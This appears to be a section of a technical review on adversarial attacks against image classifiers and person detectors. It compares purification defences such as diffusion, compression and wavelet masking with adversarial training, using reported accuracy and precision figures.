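*Keep It Real* (2025) reports two attacks on a diffusion purifier. The first took its gradients from a U-net instead of the purifier and left 69% accuracy on 100 images at a budget of 8/255. The paper treats this as a failed attack because accuracy hadn't dropped. The second used gradients through the entire defence, and 100 steps of PGD brought accuracy down to about 19.9%, from 70.7% on clean images. That test started from only 64 correctly classified images and still took two days on two high-end graphics processors, which partly explains why so many evaluations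 use less thorough tests.

The paper mainly studies compression as a purifier, which means compressing and decompressing an image to try to remove the noise. CRDR is a learned compressor that can trade exact fidelity for realistic-looking detail. When the attacker had good gradients, CRDR's accuracy at its high-realism setting was slightly below the diffusion purifier's 19.9%, but the diffusion test is too small to rank the two methods.

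*FlowPure* (2025) tests a purifier that moves images along a smooth path learned by a neural network, and compares it with diffusion purifiers. When the attacker had full access to the purifier and classifier, the strongest attack left at most 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and less than 17% on CIFAR-100. The version of FlowPure trained with Gaussian noise did best, while the deterministic versions did worst, perhaps because they have no randomness to disturb the attacker's gradients. The paper concludes that none of the purifiers it tested, including its own, is practically viable against such an attacker. This conclusion deserves some weight because inventors rarely say this about their own defence.

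Some audio and image denoisers still offer some protection when the attacker knows about them. At some settings, Dompteur and WaveGuard forced informed attackers to use much louder noise, and sparsifying front ends kept 61% accuracy on handwritten digits. Each of these defences removes content people can hear, rebuilds the signal from a compact description, or works on very simple images.

### The comparison with adversarial training

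RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed budgets. The adversarially trained models that Pei and colleagues take from it score between 61% and 67% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with clean accuracies of 88% to 92%. These models date from 2020 to 2022, so the leaderboard's best entry today scores at least as high. They have no denoiser that could hide gradients, and their accuracy is a few points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, as is normal.

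The complete wavelet defence reached 29.48% under AutoAttack and 21.93% under PGD from its strongest attacker, at the same budget and against the easier transfer attack. Part of that gap comes from AlexNet, a small and old network. But the defence also did poorly in front of a ResNet-34. There clean accuracy was 87.06%, close to that of the adversarially trained models, while PGD from a ResNet-18 copy left 17.33%. The undefended ResNet-34 had kept 1.23%, so the defence did help. (The defender used a weaker substitute to train the regenerator in this test, which may have cost it some points.)

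Purification's reported results are better for small l2 noise. Under an l2 budget of 0.5, FreqPure scored 87.89% against PGD and 89.06% against AutoAttack, while the best adversarially trained model of similar size scored 78.80% against AutoAttack. Purification would be clearly ahead here if its figures held against attacks that use exact gradients, but that is far from certain because the MEFA framework reportedly produces stronger attacks under both norms.

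*Obfuscated Gradients* notes that adversarial training on l-infinity noise gives only limited robustness under other norms and is hard to apply to a dataset as large as ImageNet. Adversarial training also requires the training data and the ability to change the model's weights.

Nayak and colleagues consider a company that offers a trained model through an online interface but won't release the weights or the data. Outsiders can't run a white-box attack on that model. Whoever maintains the system may be unable to retrain it, but they can put a denoiser in front of it. *LightPure* (2024), which describes a purifier for mobile phones, adds that an attacker with complete access to a system might well choose a more direct attack than adversarial noise.

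The argument is reasonable for a system whose internals stay secret, but the defence still needs a strong black-box test. A realistic black-box attacker will use the best copying method and the largest substitute available, so the bottom row of the table is the relevant one. Such an attacker can also query the defended system while searching for noise, whereas Nayak and colleagues ran all their attacks on the copy. Athalye and Carlini say that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box attacks.

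An image denoiser built into a phone or published as open code gets no help from this argument, because anyone can take it apart.

### Patches and printed textures

All the attacks so far make small changes to the whole image. In a patch attack, the attacker can instead paint anything inside a limited area, such as a square of cardboard held up to a camera. A texture attack covers a person's clothes with a printed pattern. Attackers often use these methods to try to stop an object detector, a model that finds and labels things in a scene, from detecting the person.

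Removing high frequencies does little against patch-based and texture-based attacks. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* points out that patches and textures contain large blocks of colour, which denoisers are unlikely to remove. A uniform block has nonzero detail coefficients only at its borders, so a denoiser that deletes detail leaves the block in place. Top-k selection would keep the borders too, since a strong edge produces some of the largest coefficients in the picture.

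The defence in that paper reverses the logic of top-k. Its inventors found that patches and textures have much larger detail coefficients than ordinary parts of a photograph, so it treats large coefficients as suspicious. It computes the size of the detail at each position and level, marks the regions where this exceeds a threshold, and blurs them. The detector then examines the blurred image. (Top-k assumes faint noise over a strong picture. Here the attack is the strongest thing in the picture.)

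The next table gives average precision for finding people, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses someone or reports a person who isn't there. In every attack, the attacker accounted for the defence. The detector is Faster R-CNN, and its adversarial training used l-infinity noise with a budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Cardboard patch | T-shirt patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
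|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| JPEG-based filter | 30.8 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Wavelet masking | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial training | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Adversarial training and JPEG-based filter | 52.6 | 8.0 | 26.0 | 39.2 |
| Adversarial training and wavelet masking | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

The JPEG-based filter almost always makes the detector slightly worse. Wavelet masking helps a lot against patches but very little against textures unless it is combined with adversarial training. The camouflage texture can use only four muted colours, which keeps its wavelet coefficients small and makes them harder to tell apart from those of ordinary clothing.

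Masking also protects less when the attacker knows about it. Against the cardboard patch, masking alone scored 83.8 when the attacker was unaware of it and 58.8 against the strongest of three adaptive attacks. That attack stayed below the threshold by restricting the patch to a narrow range of brightness. When masking was combined with adversarial training, the score fell only from 93.2 to 88.0.

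The paper explains the benefit of combining masking with adversarial training by saying that masking catches strong patterns and adversarial training handles weak ones. To support this, the appendix proves that if no pixel changes by more than ε, no level-i detail coefficient can exceed 2^i · ε. But the text then relies on the converse, that small detail coefficients imply small pixel changes, which is false. For example, darkening a whole shirt evenly by 100 steps creates no detail inside the shirt. The case for the combination therefore rests on the experiments, and an attacker who uses broad, smooth colour changes might do better than the paper's three adaptive attacks.

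The wavelets contribute information about location. When the researchers replaced them with a Fourier or cosine transform, the score against the cardboard patch dropped from 88.0 to about 55.5, the same as for adversarial training alone. Masking adds nothing to adversarial training against the faint noise discussed in the rest of this section. Under one such attack, NumbOD, the detector scored 18.5 with masking alone, 93.3 with adversarial training alone and 93.2 with both.
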